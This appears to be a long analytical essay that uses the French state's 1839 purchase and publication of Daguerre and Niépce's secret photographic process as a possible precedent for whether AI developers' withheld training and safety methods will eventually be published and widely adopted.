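# Niépce and Daguerre's secret photographic process as a precedent for withheld AI training and safety methods

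## The argument from photography to AI, and the terms it needs

Companies that build artificial intelligence keep much of their working knowledge secret, including some safety methods, such as ways to make an AI model refuse a dangerous request or to test whether it will. When a company withholds such a method, every other developer must do without it or rediscover it. Nobody yet knows how this will end, but photography offers an older case whose outcome is known. Its first practical process began as a secret that the inventors hoped to sell, and in 1839 the French state bought the secret and published it. The question is whether that history predicts how AI developers' safety methods will spread.

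Nicéphore Niépce, a country gentleman, made lasting images with a camera in the 1820s, and in 1829 he became partners with Louis Daguerre, a Parisian painter and showman. Niépce died in 1833, and Daguerre went on to develop a much faster process, which he named the daguerreotype. He looked for private buyers and found none. The French state then granted pensions to Daguerre and to Niépce's son, and on 19 August 1839 the process was explained at a crowded meeting in Paris, as the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Daguerre (1787–1851) and the Invention of Photography* recounts.

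### Secrets, patents and buyouts

A trade secret is knowledge that earns money because others lack it. *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* lists four conditions under US law: there must be information; it must have actual or potential economic value; others who could profit from it must not generally know it or be able to ascertain it "by proper means"; and the owner must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Because of the third condition, the owner can sue a thief but has no claim against someone who buys the product and works out how it was made. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* calls such reverse engineering a textbook proper means, though it distinguishes ordinary reverse engineering from distillation, in which a developer trains one AI model on the outputs of another.

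Unlike secrecy, a patent requires the inventor to publish how the invention works, in return for a temporary legal right to exclude others from using it. Written Description (2025), a blog on patent law, gives several reasons for AI developers to prefer secrecy. Secrets such as training data are easy to keep and can outlast a patent, while a patent application may become public within 18 months and the patent office may reject it. Information counts as a trade secret only if outsiders cannot readily work it out, so a patent holder would have trouble detecting a rival's use of it.

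A buyout is a payment by a government or other body to an inventor so that everyone may use the invention. In *Patent Buyouts* (1998), the economist Michael Kremer took the French purchase as his model case. He wanted to pay inventors without the monopoly prices that patents allow or the money that rivals waste on inventing around them. He proposed that governments hold an auction to learn what a patent is worth to a private owner, then offer the inventor that sum times a markup. The markup reflects his working assumption that an invention is worth about twice as much to society as to its owner. Most of the patents would then become free for everyone to use, but a few would be sold to the highest bidder so that bidders had a reason to bid what they thought a patent was worth.

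France bought a secret, not a patent as Kremer writes. In June 1839 the interior minister told the Chamber of Deputies that the invention could not be secured by patent and must "belong to all, or remain unknown". His speech is printed in the English edition of Daguerre's *History and Practice of Photogenic Drawing* (1839). A buyer can read a patented invention before paying for it, but must pay for a secret first or send someone trusted to look.

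Even a full description leaves out tacit knowledge, which is skill that written instructions do not convey and that people learn by practice or from a practitioner. J. S. Memes, who translated Daguerre's manual, added from his own trials that the work demanded "exquisite polish of the plate" and extreme cleanliness. Under the polishing instructions, the operator strikes outwards in circles, pressing "lightly and evenly", but a reader learns how lightly to press by spoiling plates.

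Independent rediscovery means finding a withheld method, or one that does the same job, without access to the secret. In England, William Henry Fox Talbot developed a photographic process, the calotype, independently of Daguerre. Every trade secret is open to independent rediscovery, since its owner has no right to stop it.

### What an AI developer can withhold

A language model is a program that produces text using a very large set of numbers called weights, each of which sets the strength of a connection between two simple processing units. Nobody chooses these numbers by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages that produce them. First, people collect and clean text, removing duplicates and some harmful material. Then, in pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights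 when the model makes mistakes. The model's task is mostly to predict the next piece of text. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes an unreliable assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into something people can use. They train it further on chosen examples and reward answers that people prefer or, in fields like mathematics, that a computer can check. They alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them.

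The finished model is the set of weights that training produces. The training method is the data, procedures and settings used to produce them. A company can let anyone download the weights, which is what "open weights" means, without disclosing anything about how it made them.

A safety method is a technique for making a model behave as intended, or for testing whether it does. Some safety methods are part of training, such as rewarding a model for turning down dangerous requests. Others are separate from the model, such as a filter that blocks harmful questions and answers, or a test before release of whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The type of method affects how easily another company could use it. The company could probably fit a filter of the same design to its own model quickly, but a training recipe may require data or chips that it doesn't have.

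xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, is an example of a developer with a public product and a secret method. Anyone can put questions to Grok. Yet in contesting AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data, xAI maintains that it has found novel ways of using data to train its models and that their secrecy is paramount to its competitive advantage. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI doubts that one of xAI's constitutional arguments will succeed, but the commercial claim is clear enough. Daguerre was in much the same position in early 1839. Members of the Académie des Sciences had seen his pictures in January, and seeing a picture did not tell them how to make one.

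### The argument in five steps

With these terms the argument from precedent runs as follows.

1. The inventors of photography kept a valuable method secret for profit.
2. The secrecy failed commercially and ended in publication.
3. Publication made the method spread and improve.
4. AI safety methods resemble the daguerreotype in whatever caused 2 and 3.
5. So AI safety methods too will be withheld for a time, then published and widely used.

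Letters and contracts may show what the partners agreed to hide, from whom, and whether money was the motive, all of which bear on premise 1. The partners would also have had reason to keep quiet if the process did not yet work, and according to the Metropolitan Museum of Art, they still had no practical, reliable process when Niépce died. The evidence for the commercial failure in premise 2 is the terms Daguerre offered, who turned them down, and why. Premise 2 also suggests that this failure led to the publication, which the papers might not confirm even if they confirm the failure.

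Testing premise 3 requires a comparison. Photographers took up the daguerreotype quickly once it was free, but they might have done so under licence too. The useful evidence comes from places where the law differed, above all England, where a patent applied.

The argument depends mostly on the resemblance in premise 4. Testing it requires identifying what made the secret fail and the method spread, then looking for the same cause in AI. The cause may have been that the process was easy to copy once known, that written instructions were enough, or that a government wanted it published. For AI, the evidence is which safety methods developers have published and which ones others have adopted. Adoption means actual use, which may or may not follow publication. The cost of adoption, the tacit knowledge it required, and publication norms (the expectations researchers share about what to make public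 and when) also matter.

The prediction in step 5 can turn out to be only partly right. A company may publish a safety method that nobody uses, or its rivals may rediscover one that it never published. Dated cases of both kinds would help to test the prediction, as would examples of methods that stayed secret for years.

### Profit, misuse and embarrassment

According to Premise 1, the inventors kept their process secret for profit. AI developers have other reasons for secrecy, including fear of misuse. When a company withholds a method because rivals would gain from it, a large enough payment could in principle make up for the loss from publishing. A pension would not prevent misuse, because people who want to get round a model's safeguards could still learn how from a published paper on the subject. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues address this problem in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing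 Decisions*, a review written for AI laboratories, on the ground that findings in AI can contribute to catastrophic risk.

Fear of embarrassment is another reason to withhold safety research, since a test may show the company's own product behaving badly. According to current and former employees cited in *On closed-door AI safety research*, frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models of their time) leave some safety research unpublished, partly because of public relations concerns, or delay its publication with long embargoes. The essay calls this evidence limited and anecdotal. It also mentions more ordinary obstacles, such as the time it takes to write a paper.

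Outsiders will often struggle to tell these reasons apart, because a company can give one and act on another. Its conduct can help a little. A developer that shares a method with rivals in confidence but keeps it from the public is acting as though it fears misuse, since a developer protecting its profits would keep the method from rivals first. The law may make the reasons even harder to distinguish. Lawfare warns that the trade-secret exemptions in some AI transparency bills could protect information even where the safety stakes are high, and recommends a public-interest exception.

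In his 1839 speech, the French minister gave only a financial reason for the secrecy, which was that the inventors had no other way to recover the cost of their experiments. If fear of misuse or embarrassment explains most of what AI developers withhold, premise 4 is much weaker.

### Photography as an analogy for AI

Writers on AI already compare it to photography, usually to make a point about art. The psychologist Danny Oppenheimer begins *The Prompt Engineer Is the Artist of Our Age* with the painter Paul Delaroche, who reportedly declared painting dead after seeing a daguerreotype in 1839. Oppenheimer argues that painting then flourished because the camera had freed it from realism, and that AI will expand art in the same way. *Can Computers Create Art?* (2018) had earlier opened its history of photography with the same quotation.

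Emily Doucet called this "a bad analogy" in *Photography as historical analogy* (March 2026), an issue of her newsletter *nothing new under the sun*. Following the art historian Stephen Bann, she points out that the Delaroche line is closer to myth than to testimony. The earliest sourced version dates from 1873, according to *Dream machine* (2026). Delaroche did write a letter for the French deputies in 1839, partly reproduced in Daguerre's manual, in which he called the discovery "an immense service already rendered to art".

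Doucet objects more broadly to the argument that because people feared a new technology and then accepted it, every later technology will be fine and its critics are only afraid. She says that taking the history seriously would lead to different lessons. She mentions that the French state bought the process so that citizens could use and adapt it freely, but also that photography came under increasingly monopolistic corporate control towards the end of the century.

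She is writing about art rather than secrecy, but her warning applies here too. The five steps above also lead to a comfortable ending, which is a reason to examine them more critically. If companies could gain control of photography decades after its founding method became free, wide use of a published method does not determine who eventually controls the technology.

No one seems to have published a comparison between Daguerre's secret and the safety methods of AI developers. The closest is a short column by Crowe (2010), who took up a claim in *Wired* that the release of 1839 was the first instance of open source, but he had software companies in mind. The five steps draw on separate literatures on the history of photography, patents and openness in AI.

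*AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google, objects that people who liken AI to the printing press rarely say which property of the press they mean. It separates structural consequences, which follow from how a technology works, from contingent ones, which depend on choices and institutions. The press's identical copies were a structural consequence, while the split in the Catholic Church was contingent because it also took vernacular translations and the protection of local princes.

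The minister remarked that everyone could use the daguerreotype process as soon as it became known, which was close to a structural consequence of how the process worked. The state's purchase of the process looks contingent, because it depended a good deal on François Arago, an astronomer and member of the Chamber of Deputies who took up Daguerre's cause. A structural consequence is a better reason to expect the same thing again with AI safety methods, provided that anyone who learns those methods can also use them.

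A single precedent can refute a general claim. The 1839 buyout of the photographic process disproves the claim that no government would ever pay inventors to give their secret away. A precedent can also suggest a cause to look for in other cases. It cannot show how often such things happen, or which of the circumstances mattered, since they were all present at once. Kremer found at least two government buyouts in the early nineteenth century, and the other, of Eli Whitney's cotton gin, is not encouraging. South Carolina bought the rights in 1802 for $50,000, stopped paying the following year, sued to recover what it had already paid and had Whitney arrested, before the legislature reversed itself in 1804.

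Another difficulty is that some secrets may never become known. Daguerre's is famous because it was revealed. An inventor who died without disclosing a process may have left historians no evidence of it, and the same is true of any AI method that a company never mentions.

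## How Niépce and Daguerre kept their processes secret and failed to sell them, 1827–1839

Niépce and Daguerre had two secret processes. Their partnership began with a slow one and ended with an attempt to sell a faster one. Both processes used a camera obscura, a dark box with a lens that projects an image of the scene outside onto a surface at the back. Artists had long traced such images by hand. In 1802 the Englishman Thomas Wedgwood published an attempt to record them on paper or leather treated with a silver salt. The camera image was too faint to affect the salt, and the copies he made of other things turned black in daylight.

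### Heliography

Niépce's process depended on bitumen of Judea, a natural asphalt that hardens where light strikes it. Daguerre's 1839 manual includes the step-by-step description that Niépce wrote for him in 1829, when they were partners. Niépce half filled a wine glass with powdered bitumen, added oil of lavender drop by drop until the powder would absorb no more, and warmed the mixture into a varnish. He used a roll of soft skin to spread a very thin coat on a polished plate of silvered copper. He then dried the plate on hot iron and protected it from moisture, including his own breath.

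Niépce then exposed the plate in the camera, which left no visible image. He bathed it in one part oil of lavender to ten parts white petroleum, which dissolved the bitumen that the light had not hardened, and rinsed it under a gentle stream of water. The hardened bitumen formed the light parts of the picture and the bare metal the dark parts. He could darken the metal further with iodine fumes and then remove the bitumen with alcohol.

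The same varnish could copy an engraving without a camera. Niépce made the printed sheet translucent, laid it on a coated plate and left both in the sun, so that the ink shaded the bitumen under it. After the solvent bath, acid etched the unprotected lines, and a printer could ink the plate and make copies. By 1826 he had made such a plate from a portrait of Cardinal d'Amboise, though the engraver Lemaître had to deepen its lines by hand. Apenas Imagens' *Niépce, Daguerre and the invention of photography* argues that an entrepreneur would have started selling this process at once. But Niépce wanted to make pictures with a camera, and that process was much further from working.

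Heliography needed extremely long exposures in the camera. Distillations, a history of science magazine, gives eight hours for the surviving view from Niépce's workroom window, and Arago gave a figure of ten or twelve hours in 1839. In that time the shadows moved from one side of a building to the other, which made the building look flat in the picture.

Few people wanted Niépce's process once it was public. According to *Reconstitution du premier procédé photographique mis au point par Joseph Nicéphore Niépce* (1991), nobody had repeated it since the time of its invention, and writers had often misunderstood its steps. The most likely reason for the lack of interest is that the French state published a far better process on the same day.

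### The daguerreotype

Daguerre divided his own method into five operations.

1. The operator polishes a plate of silvered copper with fine pumice, olive oil and cotton, wipes it with dilute nitric acid, and heats it for at least five minutes until a white film covers the silver. After cooling the plate quickly on stone or metal, the operator polishes it again and repeats the acid treatment three times.
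2. In a darkened room, the operator fixes the plate face down in a closed box above a dish of iodine. The vapour turns the silver golden yellow in anything from five minutes to half an hour. If the colour goes on to violet, the operator must start again from the polishing.
3. Within an hour, the plate goes into the camera. In Paris the exposure takes between three and thirty minutes. Three or four are enough for a bright subject in June, seven or eight in September. The plate still looks blank afterwards.
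4. The operator sets the plate at an angle above a cup of mercury and heats the mercury to 60°C. After several minutes the picture begins to appear, and the operator watches it through a small pane by the light of a taper.
5. A bath of strong salt water or, better, of hyposulphite of soda removes the iodine coating, which would otherwise go on reacting to light. A rinse in hot distilled water finishes the picture.

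Iodine and silver form a compound that light alters. Mercury settles where the light has acted and forms the pale parts of the picture, while the polished silver forms the dark parts. Arago estimated that the whole process took 30 to 45 minutes.

### What a rival could learn from a finished plate

The last step in making a daguerreotype removed the iodine that had made the plate sensitive to light. Anyone who held the finished plate could tell that it was silver on copper, but the only trace of the mercury was a pale deposit that came away at a touch. A magnifying glass showed more detail in the picture but nothing of the chemistry. Samuel Morse, the telegraph inventor, had once tried to fix camera images himself, as he recalled in a letter of March 1839 in *Niépce correspondance et papiers*. That month he looked at one of Daguerre's street views through a powerful lens and could read the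 lettering on a distant sign, according to Newhall (1990), in *Eighteen Thirty-Nine*.

The physicist James Forbes studied the problem more closely. His 1839 journal, printed in *Niépce correspondance et papiers*, describes a detailed examination of pictures made by both methods. He supposed that the plates carried either a clear varnish that whitened in light or a coating whose unchanged parts the inventors then removed with some chemical, and he thought the second more probable. He was partly right, since both inventors did wash their plates after exposure, but he did not discover the use of iodine or mercury.

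Someone working from scratch, without a plate to study, would instead have struggled to tell whether they were making progress. The chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac told the Chamber of Peers that the steps had no obvious connection with one another and that the picture did not visibly improve from one to the next, appearing only near the end. An experimenter who put iodine on silver, exposed it and saw a blank plate had every reason to give up. Gay-Lussac concluded that Daguerre had little to fear from rivals if he kept the process secret. However, Gay-Lussac was recommending the purchase, and the secret was more worth buying if others were unlikely to discover it.

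Niépce's experience independently supports him, though. In May 1831 Daguerre wrote urging Niépce to try iodine on silver. Niépce was by then the most experienced person in the world at this kind of work, and he spent months experimenting with these two principal materials. His letters in Daguerre's manual report that the plates responded quickly, but the lights and shadows came out reversed and the image would not last. Once, using tinned iron, he got the tones the right way round, but he could never do it again. In November he declared the thing impossible and regretted the time he had lost. Daguerre later solved the problem by using mercury.

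So the process was hard to work out from a finished picture, or even from part of the recipe. But this did not stop others from developing a different way to make lasting pictures, as Talbot was doing in England with paper.

### London, 1827

Niépce first tried to win recognition for heliography without explaining it. In 1827 he travelled to England, where his brother Claude was ill. Claude had gone to London ten years earlier to find investors for an internal combustion engine the brothers had invented. They had patented it in France but had never made money from it.

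At Kew, Niépce met Francis Bauer, a botanical artist and Fellow of the Royal Society, and wrote a notice of his own work to go with some sample plates. In the notice, dated 8 December 1827 and titled *Heliography* in a modern edition, he admitted that the pictures on pewter were too weak in tone, that his engraving was poor, and that he lacked a good camera. He would not describe his method. He regretted that he could not explain the improvements closest to "the principle of my discovery", but thought his readers could form an opinion without them. He formally declared that he was the inventor and had told nobody the secret. He was therefore claiming priority and appealing for support while withholding the part that another experimenter could have checked.

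Accounts differ on what the Royal Society did with Niépce's memoir. Arago told the French deputies in 1839 that Niépce had presented a paper to the Society. Apenas Imagens says he failed to get a hearing at any of its meetings, probably because he was too secretive. Niépce's published papers don't fully support either account. In April 1839 the son of Sir Everard Home, a former vice-president of the Society, wrote to Bauer about the original memoir. The letter, in *Niépce correspondance et papiers*, says the memoir was in a cover that Sir Everard had addressed to Bauer in his own hand and closed with his own seal. So the memoir reached a senior officer of the Society, and he seems to have sent it back, although the editors put this as a question. The letter mentions no reading before the members, no vote and no reason for a refusal.

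The physicist Charles Wheatstone had heard another explanation, that the Society rejected the paper at the urging of the chemist William Hyde Wollaston, according to the Royal Society's catalogue entry for *Letter, from Charles Wheatstone to Sir John Herschel* (February 1839). This was gossip eleven years after the event, it placed the visit in the wrong year, and the entry gives no motive for Wollaston. Later writers infer that secrecy was the obstacle, and they may well be right, since a scientific society can do little with a result whose method the author withholds. Niépce submitted a paper that got at least as far as Home, but it is too strong to say he presented it.

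### The partnership

Early in 1826 a cousin of Niépce's bought lenses for him in Paris from the opticians Vincent and Charles Chevalier, who also supplied Daguerre. Charles told Daguerre about Niépce, and Daguerre wrote to him. Apenas Imagens quotes Niépce, who was puzzled that this stranger claimed to have already achieved something impressive but asked in the same letter whether the whole idea was possible.

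Niépce made inquiries about Daguerre. Mentienne, in *La découverte de la photographie en 1839* (1892), says that Niépce was suspicious and waited a year before asking Lemaître for a reference. The book is a defence of Daguerre, who was a close friend of Mentienne's father, but Niépce's own letters clearly show his caution. Lemaître replied in February 1827 that Daguerre had a rare understanding of machines and of the effects of light. Niépce visited Daguerre in Paris on the way to England. According to Bicentennial of Photography's *Nicéphore Niépce, Daguerre and the Physautotype*, he hoped above all for a brighter camera that would shorten his exposures.

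Niépce and Daguerre signed a deed of partnership in December 1829 that treated heliography as an existing discovery in need of improvement. Niépce contributed the invention and had to disclose it fully, while Daguerre contributed a new camera design and his labour. They would share the proceeds equally, and Daguerre would owe damages if he betrayed the secret. The stated purpose was to perfect the process and obtain "all the possible advantages of this new industry", a clear statement of the profit motive in premise 1. Two other clauses became important later. If a partner died, his natural heir would take his place for ten years, and nobody was to announce the discovery without both partners' names.

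Each man had signed before he knew what the other had. Niépce expected a marvellous camera and Daguerre expected something much better than bitumen, and Apenas Imagens describes the exchange as a mutual disappointment. Together they developed the physautotype, for which they coated plates with the residue of distilled lavender oil and brought out the picture with petroleum vapour. This reduced the exposure to seven or eight hours for a landscape and about three for a sunlit monument, which was still too long for portraits.

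Niépce died on 5 July 1833 and his son Isidore inherited his place. Isidore had written instructions, but Bicentennial of Photography's *Isidore Niépce and Daguerre* reports that he could not reproduce his father's processes, and in 1837 he was himself complaining of his lack of success. Daguerre continued working alone. By 1835 he was getting positive pictures with much shorter exposures, and in 1837 he managed to fix them.

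The partners had no finished product until about 1837, so for most of the decade after the London visit they were hiding unfinished research. Forbes heard in 1839 that Daguerre had possessed his secret "for 3 years at least", and saw a picture that old. Even by that account, the partners kept a process good enough to sell secret for only about three years.

Daguerre used the new process to change the terms of his partnership with Isidore. In 1835 he got Isidore to agree to a new name for the firm, with Daguerre's name first and the discovery credited to Daguerre and the late Nicéphore Niépce. On 13 June 1837 they signed a definitive agreement under which the new process would carry Daguerre's name alone. In it, Isidore acknowledged that Daguerre had explained the process to him. The later deeds also recorded that the process was sixty or eighty times faster than the old methods, which fits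 the times Forbes noted down, five or six hours for the old methods and five minutes for the new one.

Isidore later described this as blackmail. By his account, Daguerre threatened to publish only the elder Niépce's process and release his own later, when heliography would be worthless. Isidore objected that the deed of 1829 forbade this, and Daguerre replied that his process had nothing in common with heliography and was his to hide. Isidore published this account in 1841, after he had turned against Daguerre. He had given Forbes a milder one in 1839, when he did not deny that Daguerre's improvement was a most important one and said he had given up his father's claim to the title "in order to share the profits". Both accounts could be true. Either way, Isidore was in a weak bargaining position, because he could not sell a process he did not know and Daguerre could decide when to tell him.

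### The attempted sale

By the autumn of 1837 the partners had a process that people might want. Isidore wrote on 1 November that he needed almost a whole day to make one picture while Daguerre needed only four minutes, and that nobody who knew both methods would use the old one. They offered the secret to a single buyer for 200,000 francs, or to a group of 100 to 400 subscribers who would each pay 1,000 francs. Newhall found that a good meal with wine cost two francs in Paris in 1848. At that price, a subscription cost as much as about 500 meals.

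Nobody bought the process. The economist Kenneth Arrow described the general difficulty of selling information in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth before seeing it, but has no need to pay once they have seen it. If Daguerre had told a buyer that the secret was iodine and mercury, he could not have taken the information back when the buyer refused his price. A patent would have avoided this problem, but Arago reported that Daguerre had considered one and decided it was unsuitable.

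Daguerre had an advantage over the seller in Arrow's paradox because he could show pictures that proved his method worked, at least in his own hands, without revealing how he made them. But potential subscribers could not learn from the pictures whether they would succeed with the method themselves, what the materials cost, or how soon a competitor would find something as good. Apenas Imagens lists the size of the investment and the awkwardness of buying a secret among the reasons people did not subscribe.

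Selling to many subscribers created a further problem. Each of several hundred people would know the whole process and could pass it on, so a customer who expected a leak had good reason to keep his 1,000 francs and wait. Selling to a single buyer would have avoided this at first, but Gay-Lussac noticed that one person could not make enough use of a method for producing quick and exact pictures. Its natural users were travellers, architects, painters and naturalists, who were scattered everywhere. To profit from the process, the buyer would have had to teach it to them, and would then have faced the same problem as Daguerre.

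The date of the failed subscription is less certain than the reasons it failed. A chapter title in Josef Maria Eder's *History of Photography* dates it to 1837, but a footnote in Daguerre's manual shows that the partners were still only considering a subscription in November of that year. Daguerre later circulated a broadside promising that anyone would be able to take detailed views in a few minutes, with no knowledge of drawing or chemistry. It announced that an exhibition of about forty pictures and a subscription would both open on 15 January 1839. Neither took place as planned, because by then Daguerre had found a different kind of buyer.

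Premise 2 therefore needs a qualification. Private buyers had turned the secret down, but the last offer to sell it was never tested. The interior minister also told the deputies that foreign sovereigns had made offers high enough to justify a price of 200,000 francs. He named none of them, and he had a reason to exaggerate because he wanted the deputies to pass his bill. If the offers were real, only the sale to private customers failed, and another government might have bought the process and kept it secret.

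### Arago

Daguerre got around the paradox by confiding his whole method to Arago, whose word other people would accept. Arago was perpetual secretary of the Académie des Sciences and could judge the chemistry; he was also a deputy and knew how to get money voted. He could now vouch for the process to a buyer that had not seen it. He had in mind the French state, which would grant the pensions that summer.

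The press had already reported the discovery. A modern catalogue lists Delphine de Girardin's column in *La Presse* of 29 December 1838 as an announcement of the daguerreotype's discovery. On 6 January 1839 the *Gazette de France* reported that Daguerre worked on polished metal, not paper, and that Arago, the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot and the naturalist Alexander von Humboldt had verified the results.

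The next day, 7 January 1839, Arago addressed the Académie. He described Daguerre's views of the Louvre gallery, the towers of Notre-Dame and the bridges over the Seine, in which anything that had kept still looked just as precise under a magnifying glass. He did not explain how Daguerre had made them. He said the government should compensate Daguerre directly and France should then give the discovery to the whole world. Arago kept the secret. In July he told the deputies that he had known it for some months and had put off his own research with it until everyone else could start on equal terms.

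## The French state buys and publishes the process, 1839

On 14 June 1839 the interior minister, Tannegui Duchâtel, signed a provisional agreement with Daguerre and Isidore Niépce. The partners deposited full descriptions of heliography and the daguerreotype under seal. Daguerre added the secret of the Diorama, his theatre, burned down that March, where huge painted scenes seemed to pass from day to night. In return the minister promised only to ask parliament for two pensions.

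The agreement, printed in Daguerre's manual, shows how a government can buy a secret before seeing it. Arago, who already knew the process, had to check the descriptions and certify that they were correct. Nobody would open the packet until parliament had passed the bill, after which Daguerre would demonstrate the process to a government commission if asked. If parliament did not pass the bill that session, the agreement would lapse and the partners would get their packet back unopened. Under this arrangement, which a lawyer would now call escrow, Daguerre no longer had to tell a buyer everything and then hope to be paid.

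Arago, however, would still have known the process even if the packet had stayed unopened. By the end of July Gay-Lussac knew it too, because Daguerre had described every operation to him. If the bill had failed, the secret would have depended on both men's discretion. The state relied just as heavily on their assessments of the process. Of the nine deputies on the committee that examined the bill, only Arago had watched Daguerre work and tried the process himself, and Gay-Lussac admitted to the peers that he had not tried it.

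Daguerre also had to publish any improvements he made later. Arago thought this promise was clearly valuable, because a very slight advance would make portraits possible. But the agreement set no deadline or penalty, and Daguerre's pension was fixed, so improving the process would not increase it.

### The price

Duchâtel told the deputies that the partners had first asked for 200,000 francs, the price at which they had earlier offered the secret to a single private buyer. The government proposed pensions instead: 6,000 francs a year to Daguerre and 4,000 to Isidore, with half of each continuing to a widow. (Later accounts sometimes get these figures wrong. Newhall gives Isidore 2,000, for example, but the bill is clear.)

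The pensions totalled 10,000 francs a year, or 5% of the full price of 200,000 francs. If the state had borrowed that price at 5%, it would have paid the same amount in interest every year for ever, whereas pensions eventually end. Daguerre died on 10 July 1851 (Perrine, 2017, *Histoire(s) de la photographie*), so he drew his share for just under twelve years and received about 72,000 francs. Isidore lived until 1868 and, if he drew his pension until then, received about 116,000 francs over 29 years.

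Together the two men's payments came to 188,000 francs, close to the asking price, but they were spread over years. At 5% interest, they were worth about 114,000 francs in 1839 (53,000 and 61,000). The widows' half-pensions would add to this. So the state paid somewhat more than half of what the partners had first asked. Nobody could have known this at the time, because it depended on how long the two middle-aged men would live.

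The reward was still generous by the standards of the day. Newhall reckons that 6,000 francs was a livable salary. A better comparison is with the awards of the Société d'encouragement pour l'industrie nationale, a leading French society for rewarding inventors. *Inventing Prizes*, by the economic historian B. Zorina Khan (2015), shows that the society gave out 498,738 francs between 1802 and 1851, an average of just under 10,000 a year. The two pensions therefore cost the state about as much each year as the society spent on all its inventors.

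Arago disliked any suggestion that the parties had haggled. He told the deputies that he had only asked Daguerre whether he would prefer a pension or a single payment, and that Daguerre chose the pension because a lump sum might give the transaction "the base character of a sale". By this account, Daguerre himself proposed 8,000 francs, to be split equally. The government then raised his half by 2,000 in return for the Diorama secret and the promise of future improvements. This is hard to reconcile with Duchâtel's figure of 200,000, unless the partners first named the larger sum and Daguerre named the smaller one after they began discussing pensions. The arrangement was still a sale, since the agreement describes the pensions as "the price of these rights given up".

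### The case made to parliament

Duchâtel presented the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 15 June. He said that once the process was known, the clumsiest beginner would get results as exact as an accomplished artist's. He argued that because a patent could not protect the process, it had to belong to everyone or stay unknown, and that the state had a duty to step in before its owners died and the secret was lost.

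One of the foreign sovereigns he mentioned might also have bought the process, or somebody might have rediscovered it. The law may not have prevented a patent either. France had protected inventors by statute since 1791, and its officials registered patents without examining them first, according to a footnote in Khan's working paper, so Daguerre could probably have obtained one. Enforcing it would have been difficult, because amateurs could work at home with a box, a lens and chemicals that any pharmacist sold. Duchâtel's stated reason, that everybody could use the process once it was known, fits this difficulty better than it fits a legal bar.

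Arago reported for the committee on 3 July. He said that parliament should examine the work closely to discourage mediocre inventors from applying for similar rewards, and he posed four questions: was the process new, would it serve archaeology and the fine arts, could people generally use it, and would science gain from it? His best example was Egypt, where he said one man with a daguerreotype apparatus could copy the millions of hieroglyphs on the monuments, a task that would take legions of artists scores of years. For science, he reported that the plates responded to moonlight, which had never before produced a perceptible physical effect, even when astronomers concentrated it with the most powerful lenses. He hoped for a photographic map of the moon.

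On the third test, Arago said confidently that no step was difficult and that anyone who followed a few simple directions would succeed as surely as Daguerre. Arago was the only committee member in a position to judge, and he was exceptionally skilled with optical instruments. Cost was a more definite limit. Gay-Lussac put the apparatus at about 400 francs. A plate cost three or four francs, though it could be used for a hundred pictures if the owner wiped off each one before taking the next.

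Gay-Lussac presented the bill to the Chamber of Peers on 30 July and asked why the government should buy this secret when France had so many wise laws protecting inventors. He argued that the process ought to be public, and did not claim that those laws failed to cover it. He said that others were unlikely to discover the process, that a single owner could not make full use of it, and that in private hands it "would long remain stationary, and, perhaps might retrograde", whereas general competition would improve it if it were public.

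The evidence that secrecy caused stagnation was mixed. Daguerre had reduced the exposure from hours to minutes while working alone and in secret. But secrecy had certainly slowed other people, including Arago, and Isidore's failure to repeat his father's process is a fair example of know-how being lost while an invention was kept private.

All three men also appealed to national pride. Duchâtel urged the deputies not to leave foreigners the glory of giving the discovery to the world. Gay-Lussac regretted that France had often rewarded its inventors only with fame. These appeals matter for judging the precedent because they gave the politicians a reason to pay quickly that had little to do with whether the public needed the process.

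### Talbot, Bayard and Florence

Gay-Lussac's claim that others would not find the process was tested only briefly. Hardly anyone knew before January 1839 that a good process existed, and by the end of August anyone could read how it worked. The work of three other inventors still provides some evidence about his claim.

Talbot, an English gentleman-scientist, began experimenting in 1834. According to Distillations' *Silver and Sunlight*, he treated drawing paper with salt and a silver compound, laid lace or plants on it, and put it in the sun. The next summer he tried tiny cameras with large lenses, then set the work aside. A negative of a latticed window from August 1835 survives, and when it was new he could count about 200 panes in it with a magnifying glass.

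The news from Paris alarmed Talbot, who did not know how Daguerre made his pictures and feared "the loss of all my labour" if the two processes turned out to be the same. He exhibited his own pictures at the Royal Institution in London on 25 January 1839, wrote to Arago and Biot on 29 January to claim priority, and published complete directions for his process about a month later. By the time Duchâtel told the deputies that France must buy Daguerre's process or risk losing it, anyone could already read how to make photographs by Talbot's.

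Arago left Talbot out of his history. He told the deputies that he had come across no other experimenters "of any country" between Wedgwood's attempts in 1802 and the work of Niépce and Daguerre. He did explain why a process on paper was no substitute. Daguerre had first tried paper treated with silver salts, but abandoned it because it was not sensitive enough and reversed the lights and shadows.

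Hippolyte Bayard, a clerk at the finance ministry in Paris, avoided the second of those problems. He had been studying the action of light on chemicals since 1838, and Arago's announcement in January spurred him on. On 5 February he showed the physicist César Despretz some pictures made by contact. By 20 March, according to the notebook that Perrine quotes, he was making positive pictures on paper directly in the camera, with no negative, in about an hour. By 6 April he needed 30 to 35 minutes, approaching the slow end of Daguerre's range. *The Mysteries of Early Photography* (Flores, 2023) describes laboratory tests of surviving prints that help to confirm that Bayard's processes of 1839 differed from both Daguerre's and Talbot's.

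Hercule Florence, who was born in Nice, worked much further away, in Brazil. He was employed there as a draughtsman and wanted a cheap way to print things such as pharmacy labels. He used the camera only in his early experiments. Perrine says Florence was calling his process "photographie" as early as 1833. In 2022 an international team in Portugal analysed three of his surviving prints and found two processes, one based on silver and the other on gold. Researchers cannot yet date the prints precisely.

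None of the three arrived at iodine and mercury on a silvered plate. Gay-Lussac was right on that narrow question, at least for the months in which his claim could be tested. But a rival could compete with Daguerre without knowing his process. By the spring of 1839, two other people could make lasting pictures in a camera, one of them in the same city as Daguerre. Perrine cites a count of about eighteen people who had made and fixed images in some way, but that count is too high, since it starts with Wedgwood and Davy, whose pictures went black.

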